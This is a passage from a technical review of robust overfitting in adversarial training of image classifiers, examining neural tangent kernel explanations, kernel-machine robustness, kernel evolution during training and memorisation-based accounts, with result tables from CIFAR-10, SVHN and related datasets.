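The shortfall also matters for the explanation of robust overfitting. If a finite network followed the kernel theory closely, its outputs at the peak would fit the formula for some Ξ(t), apart from the effect of its random starting point. Adv-NTK searches among these functions for the most robust one and still falls short of the peak. The search may be poor, since it makes only 50 updates and builds its kernel from fewer images. Otherwise, the peak network must have robustness that no choice of Ξ can give a fixed kernel. Fu and Wang lean towards the second explanation, since they credit the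 nonlinearity of finite networks. If they are right, part of the robustness a network loses after its peak never came from Ξ(t), so the fading of Ξ(t) cannot explain that loss.

### Does the fitted matrix have anything to do with adversarial training?

Fu and Wang say that the success of Adv-NTK justifies their theory and shows that Ξ(t) captures the robustness that adversarial training provides. The experiments show only that some settings of ϖ make the network much more robust than the plain NTK, not that adversarial training would arrive at such a setting.

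In the theory, an attack can produce any set of positive effective training times, as long as all the class scores of an image share the same time. If the actual training time t is the shortest of these, an image with effective time Ξ_i needs an attack that multiplies its error by Ξ_i/t throughout training, and some attack speed achieves this. The formula therefore allows almost any result, depending on the speeds. Adv-NTK in effect picks the speeds that help most on held-out images, whereas a real attack picks the perturbations that do the most damage to the training images.

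Another, simpler explanation for the improvement over the plain NTK is early stopping. Each of the 50 updates on CIFAR-10 moves ϖ by a distance of 0.1, so its length is at most 5. Since ϖ has 100,000 entries, the average effective training time is at most 5/√100,000, or about 0.016, whereas the plain NTK corresponds to infinite training time.

The size of the kernel's eigenvalues determines how early in training a time of 0.016 is. For three fully connected layers, a rough calculation from the network's initial variances puts the average eigenvalue between 5 and 25, depending on how one scales the images and biases. By time 0.016, standard training would have removed less than a third of the error along a pattern with an eigenvalue in that range. Adv-NTK therefore leaves most error patterns largely unfitted.

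Fu and Wang do not compare Adv-NTK with the obvious control, a plain NTK stopped early, with one training time for all images and classes. This control would use the same 2,000 held-out images to choose one number instead of 100,000. If it did as well as Adv-NTK, the separate entries of Ξ would contribute nothing, and the robustness would come from stopping early rather than from anything specific to attacks.

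Theory does not settle which outcome to expect. Hou and colleagues proved that wide networks with standard training and a suitable stopping time are minimax optimal for adversarial risk, meaning that no other method's worst-case risk shrinks at a faster rate as the dataset grows. Their result is for regression with inputs of fixed dimension, so it may have little relevance to CIFAR-10. For linear models, Scetbon and Dohmatob showed that even the best single stopping time can be far from optimal against ℓ∞ attacks, so separate training times might help.

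### Robustness from simpler kernels

Other kernels can be fairly robust without any attack during training. In *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) tested two kernels that depend only on the distance between two images. The Gaussian kernel is exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2σ²) and the Laplacian kernel is exp(−‖x − x′‖/σ), where the length scale σ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance.

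On FashionMNIST, a set of small greyscale clothing images, ridge regression with the Laplacian kernel had a clean accuracy of 90.3% and a robust accuracy of 66.3% at a budget of 8/255. LeNet, a small convolutional network, had almost the same clean accuracy after standard training (90.5%), but its robust accuracy was 26.9%. A much larger Wide ResNet had a clean accuracy of 93.6% and a robust accuracy of 0.02%.

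Some kernels outperformed adversarially trained networks. On KMNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters, Gaussian kernel logistic regression scored 73.4% at a budget of 40/255, compared with 28.0% for an adversarially trained LeNet. The LeNet had trained against a budget of only 16/255, less than half that of the test attack.

The KMNIST result needs a stronger test. With the squared loss, the same Gaussian kernel scored only 12.5%, so the choice of loss accounts for nearly all of the advantage. Every attack in the study tried to raise the cross-entropy, which can become too flat to guide an attack when a model's scores are very large. Yadav and colleagues checked for misleading gradients with SPSA, which estimates the gradient from the loss at randomly perturbed inputs. SPSA did less damage than PGD, which they take as evidence that the gradients were sound. But SPSA used the same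 loss, so a flat loss would weaken both attacks.

On SVHN, a Gaussian kernel scored 62.6% on clean images, 46.0% at 4/255 and 34.4% at 8/255. The best Adv-NTK scores for any fully connected or convolutional network are 36.4% at 4/255 and 29.5% at 8/255, though the comparison is loose because the training sets and attacks differ. The Gaussian kernel also had a length scale of 0.05, the shortest that Yadav and colleagues tried. A kernel this narrow is almost flat away from the training images, which can leave an attack without a useful direction to follow, and they report SPSA results only for the greyscale datasets. Still, if the scores hold up, an ordinary kernel can exceed Adv-NTK's robustness on SVHN without adversarial training.

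The kernels' advantage mostly disappears on CIFAR-10, where Yadav and colleagues tested only five pairs of classes, such as dogs against ships. The kernels beat fully connected networks by at most about four points, and LeNet was more robust than the kernels against ℓ∞ attacks.

Changing the ridge penalty made little difference to these kernels unless the penalty was very large, in which case robustness improved and clean accuracy fell. Early stopping acts much like a ridge penalty, so stopping slightly earlier would probably not have helped, but stopping much earlier might have. Feature learning without an attack can make a kernel less robust. Yadav and colleagues also tested a kernel that learns features by repeatedly rescaling its distance measure according to the directions in which the current model is steepest. On SVHN, this raised clean accuracy from 62.6% to 82.5% but lowered robust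 accuracy at 8/255 from 34.4% to 21.3%.

### Adversarial training of an ordinary kernel

Yadav and colleagues also developed an adversarial training method for kernels, called MARK. For two classes, logistic loss ℓ and an ℓ∞ budget of ε, it minimises

Σ_i [ ℓ(f(x_i)) + ε‖∇f(x_i)‖₁ ] + (λ/2)‖f‖²

The gradient term penalises steepness at the training images. For a small budget, it is an approximate upper bound on the extra loss an attacker can cause, because the logistic loss never changes faster than the score. The solution has the form

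f(x) = Σ_i [ α_i K(x, x_i) + β_i · ∇K(x, x_i) ]

where K is the kernel and ∇ is the gradient with respect to its second input. Adv-NTK can use only terms like the first, which compare x with the original training images. To first order, K(x, x_i + δ) equals K(x, x_i) + δ · ∇K(x, x_i), so the gradient terms let a model respond to the perturbed images as well. Fu and Wang's linearised model leaves this response out, and as the example with two weights showed earlier, it is one of the ways in which an attack can permanently change the solution.

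In a test of how much an attacker must change each image to get it misclassified, the kernels trained with MARK were the most robust models on all three greyscale datasets. On FashionMNIST, they also had the lowest clean accuracy of the models compared.

The method is also very slow for more than two classes, because the problem is not convex and the algorithm has to repeatedly project its solution onto a complicated set. Training on FashionMNIST took about 24 hours on one graphics processor. Standard kernel logistic regression took about 30 seconds, while adversarial training took 15 minutes for the fully connected network and 12 minutes for LeNet.

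### The distance from current robust networks

All these infinite-width results are far below the robust accuracy of current finite networks on CIFAR-10. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analyses the 98 models that RobustBench lists for an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Their average robust accuracy under AutoAttack is 53.44%, and the best, a very large Wide ResNet, reaches 75.28%. The highest Adv-NTK score at this budget is 26.79%.

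Fu and Wang's test was also easier than AutoAttack. They used ten steps of PGD on the squared loss, which may be a weak attack on a model that has barely fitted its labels. If all the scores are close to zero and the labels are 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest, this attack mainly lowers the correct class's score and does little to raise any other class's score. An attack on the difference between the correct class's score and another class's score could fool the model more often.

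Leaderboard entries benefit from large networks and often from generated images, so an ordinary network is a better comparison. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports 46.95% accuracy under AutoAttack for a network about the size of a ResNet-18, after plain adversarial training with ten steps of PGD. This is still 20 points above the best Adv-NTK score.

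Infinite width is probably not the main reason for this gap. Fu and Wang trained on 12,000 images without data augmentation, and their best finite network at 8/255 ended at only 26.93%. Their finite ResNet-18 ended at 15.11%, whereas the ResNet-18 that Yan and colleagues trained with SGD still had 41.73% at its last checkpoint. The attacks and training settings were not the same, but a difference of more than 26 points between two finite ResNet-18s suggests that the small dataset and the training recipe reduce robustness more than the kernel approximation does.

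## How much does the kernel change when a finite network is adversarially trained?

The kernel of a ResNet-18 changes so much during adversarial training that the untrained network's kernel predicts the result poorly. Most of the change happens early. The kernel then hardly changes for a while, but on the usual learning-rate schedule it changes again when the rate drops, which is also when robust accuracy begins to fall. Experiments that freeze the kernel partway through training suggest that much of a network's robustness depends on the kernel it has learned, although a weak attack may have inflated the highest scores.

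### When a frozen kernel is a fair approximation

Theorems about frozen kernels usually fix the number of layers and let the width grow. Hanin and Nica (2019), in *Finite Depth and Width Corrections to the Neural Tangent Kernel*, let both vary, for fully connected ReLU networks with D layers of n neurons. They take the kernel value of an input with itself and compare the average of its square, over random initialisations, with the square of its average. This ratio would be 1 if every initialisation gave the same value. They prove that, up to constant factors, it grows like

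exp(5D/n)

Widening a network therefore doesn't make its kernel predictable if the depth grows in proportion.

They also calculated how much the first training step on a single example changes this kernel value under squared loss. As a fraction of the initial value, and per unit of learning rate, the average change is of order

D²/(n · n_0) · exp(5D/n)

where n_0 is the number of input coordinates. For ten layers of 512 neurons on CIFAR-10, the exponential is about 1.1 and the whole expression about 0.00007, so such a network starts out close to the kernel regime. But training takes thousands of steps on thousands of images, and the theorem covers only the first step. It also leaves out convolutional and residual networks.

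Networks trained in the ordinary way depart much further from the frozen kernel. In *On the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel of Standard Finite-Width Convolutional Neural Network*, Samarin, Roth and Belius (2020) compared two older convolutional networks, LeNet and AlexNet, with their linearisations around the initial weights. They used squared loss and no adversarial attacks. The table gives test accuracy.

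| Network and dataset | Usual width: ordinary training (%) | Usual width: linearised (%) | Widened: ordinary training (%) | Widened: linearised (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet on MNIST (widened 60 times) | 99.2 | 93.2 | 99.4 | 98.9 |
| LeNet on CIFAR-10 (widened 60 times) | 62.5 | 42.3 | 78.8 | 65.6 |
| AlexNet on ten snake classes from ImageNet (widened 4 times) | 53.8 | 35.2 | 57.0 | 39.2 |

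On handwritten digits, the wide LeNet and its linearisation are almost equally accurate. On CIFAR-10, a gap of 13 points remains even at 60 times the usual width. Part of the gap at normal width comes from the linearised model's limited capacity. It has about 60,000 parameters to fit 500,000 targets (ten class scores for each of 50,000 images), and it reached only 42.9% accuracy on its own training set. The AlexNet figures come from single runs and 500 test images, so the change in its gap from 18.6 to 17.8 points could easily be chance.

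Whether a network of a given size stays in the kernel regime also depends on how it is trained, including the learning rate. *Spectral Evolution and Invariance in Linear-width Neural Networks* (Wang, Engel and colleagues, 2022) trained a network with 1,500 hidden neurons in several ways on 2,000 synthetic examples. With small learning rates, the kernel's eigenvalues kept their initial distribution, and the test error was 0.36 to 0.37, slightly worse than the 0.32 of a frozen-kernel model. With a much larger learning rate, one eigenvalue separated from the rest and the error fell to 0.24. Training with Adam, the predecessor of AdamW, lowered the error to 0.21.

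### Tracking the kernel through adversarial training

Loo, Hasani and colleagues, in *Evolution of Neural Tangent Kernels under Benign and Adversarial Training*, followed the empirical NTK, the kernel computed from a network's current weights. They trained ResNet-18s for 100 epochs on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with and without attacks, mostly at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. Each class score has its own kernel, so they averaged these kernels over the classes, using 500 training pictures. The distance between two kernel matrices is

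S(K₁, K₂) = 1 − Tr(K₁ᵀK₂) / (‖K₁‖ · ‖K₂‖)

The distance S treats each kernel matrix as one long list of numbers and takes one minus the cosine of the angle between the two lists. Doubling every entry of a kernel gives a matrix at distance zero from the original. S therefore measures changes in the pattern of similarities between pictures, but not changes in the kernel's overall size, which affects how fast the network learns.

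Under both standard and adversarial training, the kernel changed rapidly at first and was close to its final form within about 30 epochs, but the two final forms differed. In a third set of runs, Loo and colleagues switched from clean to perturbed images after 50 epochs, when the kernel had settled into its standard form. The kernel then moved to a new form, but this change was small compared with the initial one, so the standard kernel seems to be closer to the adversarial kernel than to the untrained one. At a budget of 8/255, the adversarial kernel took longer to settle and ended slightly further from the standard one.

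Loo and colleagues also measured the kernel's effective rank, exp(−Σ p_i ln p_i), where p_i is eigenvalue i divided by the sum of all eigenvalues. It is 1 if only one eigenvalue is nonzero and equals the number of images if all eigenvalues are equal. During these 100 epochs, the kernel had a higher effective rank under adversarial training than under standard training. To visualise the leading eigenvectors, they optimised images to match them. The resulting images looked like noise for the untrained kernel and like vague edges after standard training. After adversarial training, they clearly resembled particular classes.

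### Freezing the kernel and training on top of it

A second set of experiments tested how much robustness each kernel can support. Loo and colleagues first trained a network normally for t epochs, to weights θ_t. They then froze its kernel and trained what they call a centred model:

f_cen(x) = (θ − θ_t) · ∇θ f_θt(x)

This is the network linearised around its trained weights instead of its initial ones, with the trained network's own output removed. Its output starts at zero for every picture, so the first stage of training can influence the result only through the kernel. They also froze the batch normalisation statistics, the means and variances used to rescale values inside the network, because changing them would change the kernel.

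The table gives the CIFAR-10 results at 4/255, averaged over three runs. For comparison, ordinary adversarial training reached 81.58% clean accuracy and 51.77% robust accuracy.

| Source of the frozen kernel | Clean training on top: clean (%) | Clean training on top: robust (%) | Adversarial training on top: clean (%) | Adversarial training on top: robust (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 34.11 | 0.00 | 10.46 | 6.27 |
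| Standard training, 100 epochs | 85.06 | 41.41 | 84.85 | 76.15 |
| Adversarial training, 100 epochs | 79.65 | 55.46 | 81.23 | 57.50 |

When the second stage uses only clean training, any robustness must come from the kernel. The adversarial kernel gives 55% robust accuracy, slightly more than the network it came from. The standard kernel gives 41% on average, with a standard deviation of almost ten points, although the network it came from had no robust accuracy.

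Loo and colleagues attribute this difference to the network's training history. A network's output adds up the effects of all its training steps, and each step used the kernel as it was at that point. In standard training, the network had essentially fitted the data by epoch 30, before its kernel became most robust, so most of the fit came from early, fragile kernels. The centred model discards that fit and starts again with the later kernel.

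With the kernel held fixed, adversarial training improves robustness over clean training by 35 points on the standard kernel. On the adversarial kernel the gain is two points, about the size of the variation between runs. On the untrained kernel, adversarial training failed, with clean accuracy close to the 10% of random guessing. Poor optimisation may partly explain this failure, because Adv-NTK reached 29% at the same budget with the kernel of an infinitely wide network of three convolutional layers.

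The gain on the standard kernel is directly relevant to AT degeneration. In Fu and Wang's linearised model, clean and adversarial training on the same frozen kernel end at the same function. Here they produced very different models after the second stage. That stage was finite, so the result doesn't contradict a limit at infinite time, but it suggests that freezing the kernel is not enough to remove the attack's effect. Unlike Fu and Wang's simplified model, the centred model evaluates its features at the perturbed pictures, and its slope can change during training.

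Clean training with the kernel from epoch 10 of adversarial training gave a robust accuracy of 62.1%, compared with 55.5% for the kernel from epoch 100. The learned representation may therefore become less robust as adversarial training continues, which is impossible in any theory with a fixed kernel. In these runs, however, the robust accuracy of the networks themselves rose from 48.7% to 51.8% between the same epochs.

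### How far to trust the 76.1%

The study's abstract reports a robust accuracy of 76.1% for adversarial training on a fixed kernel. That kernel was learned from 100 epochs of clean training, so the result (76.15%, with a standard deviation of 1.91 points) does not show that the untrained kernel of NTK theory can support such robustness.

The network it outperforms is also not very strong. Ordinary adversarial training gave 51.8% robust accuracy at 4/255, while Rice and colleagues' best ResNet-18 checkpoint reached 53.3% at 8/255, a perturbation twice as large. Loo and colleagues did not tune their training settings.

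A more serious doubt concerns the attack they used, PGD, which they caution is unproven against centred models. They do not discuss a specific reason to worry. A ReLU neuron a · max(0, w·x) changes continuously as x crosses the point where w·x = 0, but its derivative with respect to w jumps from 0 to a·x. The centred model is a sum of such derivatives multiplied by the changes in the weights, so its output can jump whenever a perturbation switches a neuron on or off. PGD follows the gradient between the jumps, which contains no information about them. It could therefore miss damaging perturbations, and adversarial training against PGD could even favour models in which such perturbations are harder for PGD to find.

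One of their control experiments is consistent with this. Starting from the epoch-10 adversarial kernel, they replaced the linear model with the real network minus its output at epoch 10, which has no such jumps. They trained it on clean images with a very small learning rate. Clean accuracy was about 82%, the same as for the centred model, but robust accuracy was 45.0% instead of 62.1%. The kernel had moved a distance of only 0.014. Loo and colleagues conclude that the full gain in robustness requires a frozen kernel. However, the two models may have been similarly fragile, with PGD working better on the one without jumps.

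S can miss important changes, so the small distance isn't conclusive. When they let the batch-normalisation statistics vary while training the centred model, its clean accuracy fell from 81.7% to 30.8%, although the measured distance was only about 0.001. An attack that only queries the model's outputs, such as the one in AutoAttack, would be a better test of the 76.1% figure.

### The kernel moves again when the learning rate drops

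In *Rethinking Adversarial Training with Neural Tangent Kernel*, Li, Li and colleagues (2023) tracked the kernel for twice as long. They trained ResNet-18s at a budget of 8/255 on Rice and colleagues' 200-epoch schedule, which first cuts the learning rate after epoch 100. The kernel changed quickly for about ten epochs and hardly at all for the next 90. After the first learning-rate cut, it changed sharply again and kept changing until the end of the run.

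On this schedule, robust accuracy peaks shortly after the first cut and then falls. The kernel is therefore almost frozen before the decay and moves during it, which is hard to reconcile with any explanation based on a fixed kernel. But movement alone can't be the cause, because the kernel also moved after the cut under TE, a variant of adversarial training that avoids robust overfitting.

The kernel's final form may matter more than how much it changes. After the cut, its effective rank was about the same for standard training, one-step adversarial training and PGD training, and lower for TE. Li and colleagues conclude that effective rank does not indicate robustness, although it had seemed to in the first 100 epochs. When effective rank is high, the eigenvalues are more equal, so the network fits more of the error patterns at similar speeds, including those a kernel model would otherwise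 fit late. TE's lower rank would be consistent with its resistance to overfitting, but a single method is weak evidence.

The two studies disagree about when adversarial training produces a distinct kernel. Loo and colleagues found distinct kernels within 30 epochs, whereas Li and colleagues found that the kernels from different training methods were nearly the same at first and diverged only after the cut. The different budgets don't explain this, because a larger budget should separate the kernels more, and Li and colleagues used the larger one.

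To test their finding in practice, they trained on clean images for the first 100 epochs and used PGD only for the remaining 100. The final clean and robust accuracies were similar to full adversarial training, and the training time fell from 18,000 to 11,500 seconds. Switching after 140 epochs reduced it to 8,900 seconds. On this schedule, a network apparently doesn't need attacks during the early phase to become robust.

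Li and colleagues also examined parts of a real network that the kernel theory leaves out or simplifies. Batch normalisation normally uses running averages of the mean and variance at test time. When they replaced these with the statistics of the current batch, clean accuracy hardly changed but robust test accuracy fell considerably. They then measured how closely each class's kernel matched that class's labels, and found that the kernel had a different structure on perturbed pictures than on clean ones. Fu and Wang's linearised model assumes that the two kernels are the same. Li and colleagues prove that small perturbations barely change the kernel, but only for random perturbations that do not depend on the network. This does not cover attacks, whose perturbations depend on the network.

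### What convergence proofs guarantee

Several proofs use the near-linearity of very wide networks to show that adversarial training can succeed on the training set. This is harder to prove than for standard training because a tiny change in the weights can lead PGD to a quite different perturbation. The adversarial loss may therefore be discontinuous in the weights.

*Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks* (Gao, Cai and colleagues, 2019) treats the attack as an opponent who can choose a new loss function at every step. A wide network is almost linear in its parameters near its initial weights, so each loss is almost convex. Gradient descent therefore does nearly as well, on average over the steps, as the best fixed weights in that neighbourhood.

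For a ReLU network with D layers, their theorem says that at some step the loss under the training attack comes within ν of the lowest worst-case loss in the neighbourhood. It requires an extra step that keeps the weights of each layer within a distance R/√n of their starting values. The width n must be at least of order

R⁹D¹⁶/ν⁷

For two layers, R = 1 and ν = 0.1, this width is about 650 billion neurons per layer, ignoring constants. For two-layer networks with smooth activation functions, a width of order R⁴/ν² is enough and the extra step is unnecessary.

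The guarantee is useful only if the neighbourhood contains a robust network. Gao and colleagues show that it does for two-layer networks, assuming that the kernel can represent a function that fits every label throughout the permitted perturbations. In the one case where they calculated the required width, it grows exponentially with the number of input coordinates.

*Over-parameterized Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Plevrakis and colleagues, 2020) removed this exponential dependence for two-layer ReLU networks. It assumes inputs of length one, ℓ2 attacks of radius ρ, and training inputs at least δ apart. With N training examples and γ = δ(δ − 2ρ) > 0, the required width is polynomial in the number of input coordinates and in (N/ν)^(1/γ).

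The proof constructs a robust function directly:

f*(x) = Σ_i y_i · q(x_i · x)

Here q is a polynomial that is close to 1 when x is within ρ of x_i and close to 0 when x is at least δ − ρ away. Its degree can be as high as (24/γ) · ln(48N/ν), which is just under 300 for 50,000 training inputs spaced as far apart as random ones (δ about 1.22), with ρ = 0.05 and ν = 0.1. At that degree, the proof's bound on the polynomial's coefficients exceeds 10⁵⁰⁰, and the required width grows with them. The result is a large theoretical improvement, but it requires networks too wide to build.

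The same construction shows why these theorems imply nothing about robust test accuracy. At an input far from every training input, f* is close to zero whatever the correct label is, and f* fits random labels as well as true ones. Training need not find this function, but the theorem would hold if it did. Both papers also bound the lowest loss over all the steps, not the loss at the last one, so they don't rule out a later rise in loss, even on the training set. Gao and colleagues leave robust generalisation open, noting that extra capacity appears to improve it much less than it improves training loss.

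These proofs are consistent with the theorem by Wang, Mianjy and colleagues that lazy two-layer networks stay fragile. That fragility comes from a steep random function at initialisation, which both proofs avoid. In their two-layer analysis, Gao and colleagues pair neurons with opposite signs so that the initial output is zero. Zhang and colleagues scale the output weights so that the initial output shrinks as the network gets wider. Both proofs also allow the weights to move further when the training data require it.

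Zhang and colleagues bound the gap between their finite-width network and its linear approximation at all permitted inputs simultaneously. This matters under attack because linearisation results usually cover inputs fixed in advance, while an attacker chooses inputs after seeing the network. The bound is of order R²/n^(1/6), where n is the width and R here limits how far individual neurons' weights move, so halving the bound at fixed R takes 64 times the width.

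### What a frozen kernel can predict

A theory that assumes the kernel stays fixed at initialisation can describe networks that researchers deliberately keep close to their initial state. In Tsilivis and Kempe's experiments, attacks computed from such a kernel worked on very wide, shallow networks trained with small learning rates. These attacks do not carry over to ordinary networks. Loo and colleagues report that adversarial examples computed from a ResNet-18's initial kernel did not transfer at all to the fully trained network. The initial kernel therefore can't predict how robust such a network will be or which perturbations will fool it.

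Freezing the kernel after the early epochs is more realistic. Between about epoch 10 and the first cut in the learning rate, the linear equations could describe how the network fits the remaining errors, with the learned kernel replacing the initial one and the network's current output replacing f_0. But one has to train a network to obtain this kernel, so the theory would assume the kernel's robustness rather than predict it. The approximation also breaks down at the cut, shortly before robust accuracy begins to fall.

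An infinitely wide network can still have a kernel that changes during training. The 1/n scaling mentioned earlier, under which the neurons of a two-layer network keep moving, leads to the mean-field limit. Yang and Hu's maximal-update parametrisation (2020) extends this to deeper networks by choosing the scale of the weights and the learning rate for each layer. Hanin and Nica suggest increasing depth and width together, with a small fixed ratio of depth to width. They conjecture that such networks would be stable enough to train while their kernels still adapt to the data.

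These limits were developed for standard training. To explain robust overfitting, a theory built on them would have to describe how training on perturbed images changes the kernel, and whether the new kernel makes the network's output change more steeply around unseen images.

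## What else could make robust accuracy fall, and what do the remedies show?

The best-supported alternative is memorisation. Late in adversarial training, the network fits individual training images using details that don't help it classify other images, which makes the network easier to attack. Some methods that keep the network from fitting its training set so closely reduce the drop in robust accuracy after its peak from about eight points to less than one. Explanations based on sharp minima or the learning rate mostly describe the conditions under which networks memorise, and stability theory only gives an upper bound on the damage.

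### Learning part of the signal and memorising the rest

Li and Li (2023), in *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, prove that adversarial training can end in memorisation in a small network that learns features. Each input consists of several patches of d numbers. One patch contains the signal αy·w*, where y = ±1 is the label, w* is a fixed direction of length one and α is the strength of the signal. The other patches contain random noise at right angles to w*. The network applies each of its filters w_r to every patch. Up to a constant factor, its margin on training example i is

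α^q U + V_i, where U = Σ_r (w_r · w*)^q

Here q is an odd power (3 in the simulation), and V_i is the corresponding sum over the noise patches of example i, multiplied by the label. U measures how much of the signal the network has learned, and V_i measures how well it has memorised the noise in example i.

The training attack acts only on the signal patch, where it reduces α to α − δ. Li and Li set δ so close to α that, ignoring logarithms, a fraction of about 1/√d of the signal remains. With d = 100 and q = 3, such an attack makes the signal's contribution to the margin a thousand times smaller. Training then goes through three phases:

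1. The filters align with w* until the network classifies the clean training examples correctly.
2. The signal part almost stops growing. The clean loss is already small, and the perturbed examples contain too little signal to drive further learning.
3. The loss on the perturbed examples is still large. The network reduces it by fitting the noise in each example, until V_i alone keeps the margin positive under attack.

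The final network correctly classifies almost all clean test inputs and almost all perturbed training inputs, but its robust test error is at least about one half because the noise it has memorised does not recur in new inputs. A network with a much larger U would withstand the attack on every input, but gradient descent fits the noise first.

The theorem describes only the end of training, so it explains a large gap between robust accuracy on training data and on test data, but not why robust test accuracy peaks and then falls. It also applies to an objective that includes some loss on clean inputs, which plain adversarial training leaves out.

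In a simulation with 20 training examples, Li and Li obtained a robust training accuracy of 100%, a clean test accuracy of 98.5% and a robust test accuracy of 17.5%. The low robust test accuracy is weak evidence of memorisation because they set both α and δ to 10. An attacker can then erase the signal completely, so no classifier could exceed 50% robust test accuracy.

Memorising the training examples may also need far fewer parameters than learning a robust rule. Li and Li construct a classifier that correctly labels every permitted perturbation of each training example and acts like an ordinary, fragile classifier everywhere else. It needs about N × D more parameters than the ordinary classifier, ignoring logarithmic factors, where N is the number of training examples and D is the number of input coordinates. For CIFAR-10, N × D is about 154 million. They also prove that for some data distributions,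 any robust classifier needs a number of parameters exponential in D.

Real networks can fit the perturbed training set with fewer parameters than this. Li and Li trained 34-layer Wide ResNets adversarially on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs. Robust training accuracy was 64.2% for the narrowest network, and 79.8%, 97.4% and 99.6% for networks two, five and ten times as wide. The widest has about 48 million parameters.

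### The pictures a network cannot learn robustly

*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* identifies a group of training pictures that seem to cause much of the memorisation. It trained 60 ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10, using six robust training methods with ten random seeds per method, and tested each network at its peak. Under attack, all 60 networks misclassified the same 5,217 of the 50,000 training pictures and classified 21,899 others correctly.

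The 5,217 pictures that the study calls robustly unlearnable are unlearnable only for a given network and budget. The number falls to 1,559 for a Wide ResNet-34-10. For ResNet-18s, it falls from 5,217 when they are trained and tested at 8/255 to 642 at 4/255 and 38 at 2/255. This fits the finding that robust overfitting is much milder at small budgets.

The accompanying theorem uses a model like that of Li and Li, but with two signal directions, one of which the network cannot represent. If every training example contains the learnable signal, the network does not memorise noise, and its robust test error tends to zero. If a few examples contain only the signal it cannot represent, their loss stays high after the network has learned the learnable signal. The network then reduces that loss by memorising noise, and its robust test error rises to at least about one half, even on new inputs with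 the learnable signal.

In Li and Li's theorem, by contrast, the network memorises noise even though every example contains the same learnable signal. The different attack budgets probably explain this contrast, because Li and Li's attack removes nearly all of the signal and so makes every example hard to learn robustly.

Two experiments on CIFAR-10 support the theorem. In the first, the researchers replaced up to 20% of the learnable pictures in a training set with unlearnable ones, and robust overfitting worsened as the share increased. In the second, they randomly shuffled the labels of the unlearnable pictures. The network still reached almost 100% robust training accuracy on these pictures, and its robust test accuracy followed nearly the same curve as with the correct labels. Shuffling the labels of the same number of learnable pictures did far more harm. The correct labels of the unlearnable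 pictures therefore seem to do almost nothing to help the network resist attacks on new pictures.

In the same study, 10.2% of the test pictures were robust only at the best checkpoint of PGD training and 3.3% were robust only at the last, a net loss of 6.9 percentage points in robust accuracy. The last checkpoint still correctly classified the unperturbed versions of more than 95% of the pictures that had lost their robustness. Reversion to the standard solution would also produce this pattern, but it would not produce the near-perfect robust accuracy on the unlearnable training pictures.

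### Uncertain teachers

Adversarial distillation can reduce memorisation without removing any pictures. A robust network, the teacher, assigns probabilities to the classes, and a second network, the student, learns to reproduce these probabilities on perturbed pictures. If the teacher gives no class a high probability for a picture, training does little to make the student memorise a confident answer.

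*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* compared two teachers by their average entropy on the unlearnable pictures, a measure of uncertainty that can be at most 2.30 with ten classes. The confident teacher had an entropy of 0.059 and the uncertain one 1.882. Averaged over five distillation methods, robust accuracy under 20 steps of PGD fell from 49.7% at the best checkpoint to 42.5% at the last with the confident teacher, and from 55.5% to 55.0% with the uncertain one. Final accuracy under AutoAttack was 40.7% with the confident teacher and 50.6% with the uncertain one.

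The confident teacher was the more robust network, with 66.1% accuracy under AutoAttack compared with 57.7% for the other, so a teacher's robustness is a poor predictor of its student's. The choice of teacher matters much less when few pictures are unlearnable. Among four other teachers, the most uncertain produced a student with 55.5% robust accuracy at a budget of 8/255, while the least uncertain produced one with 41.9%. At 2/255, the corresponding figures were 80.2% and 79.5%.

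The two teachers in the main comparison differ in architecture and training as well as uncertainty. Using an earlier version of the same network as the teacher removes most of these differences. Robust overfitting was milder than usual when a ResNet-18 learned from the best checkpoint of an earlier run, but worse when it learned from that run's last checkpoint.

Fu and Wang's kernel formula allows for such a gain because the teacher's probabilities replace the labels y, so long training ends at a different function. This function can be less steep if the new targets contain less of the error patterns with small eigenvalues. The attack's regularising effect does not last longer, since the regularisation matrix Ξ(t) still loses its influence as the network fits the new targets.

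### Keeping the training loss from getting too small

Yu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond*, removed some training examples to test which ones cause the decay. When they removed perturbed pictures with a small loss from the start of training, robust overfitting disappeared. Removing those with a large loss from about epoch 100, just before the decay usually begins, did not prevent it. Most of the decay came from pictures whose loss became small only after the learning rate dropped.

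This seems to conflict with the idea that the hardest pictures cause the decay. Yu and colleagues contrast their result with a 2022 study by Dong and colleagues, which attributes the decay to pictures with a large loss. Timing may explain part of the disagreement, because a hard picture has a large loss until the network memorises it and a small loss afterwards. If so, removing pictures as soon as their loss is small would stop memorisation before it is complete.

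But this cannot explain why removing large-loss pictures failed to help, since doing so should have removed many of the hardest pictures before the network memorised them. The network can probably also overfit to pictures of moderate difficulty, so the unlearnable pictures may worsen the decay without being its only cause.

Training on fewer pictures costs robustness, so Yu and colleagues looked for ways to keep the small-loss pictures but prevent the network from fitting them too closely. They tried two methods on pictures whose loss was below a threshold:

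- Loss scaling multiplies each small loss to bring it up to the threshold. This gives the picture a larger gradient, in effect a higher learning rate.
- Weight perturbation temporarily moves the network's weights in the direction that most increases the loss on these pictures. It computes the training gradient at the perturbed weights and then applies the update to the original ones.

The table compares both methods with ordinary adversarial training at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The PGD attack has 20 steps.

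| Dataset and network | Training | PGD, best → last (%) | AutoAttack, best → last (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Ordinary | 52.29 → 44.43 | 47.99 → 42.08 |
| | Loss scaling | 56.90 → 56.87 | 28.12 → 26.93 |
| | Weight perturbation | 58.48 → 57.65 | 50.70 → 50.32 |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet-34-10 | Ordinary | 55.57 → 47.37 | 52.13 → 46.09 |
| | Loss scaling | 64.73 → 63.94 | 35.00 → 34.51 |
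| | Weight perturbation | 62.50 → 61.91 | 54.65 → 54.56 |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | Ordinary | 52.88 → 45.29 | 45.09 → 40.36 |
| | Loss scaling | 64.28 → 62.30 | 34.48 → 32.33 |
| | Weight perturbation | 60.34 → 57.79 | 51.90 → 49.76 |
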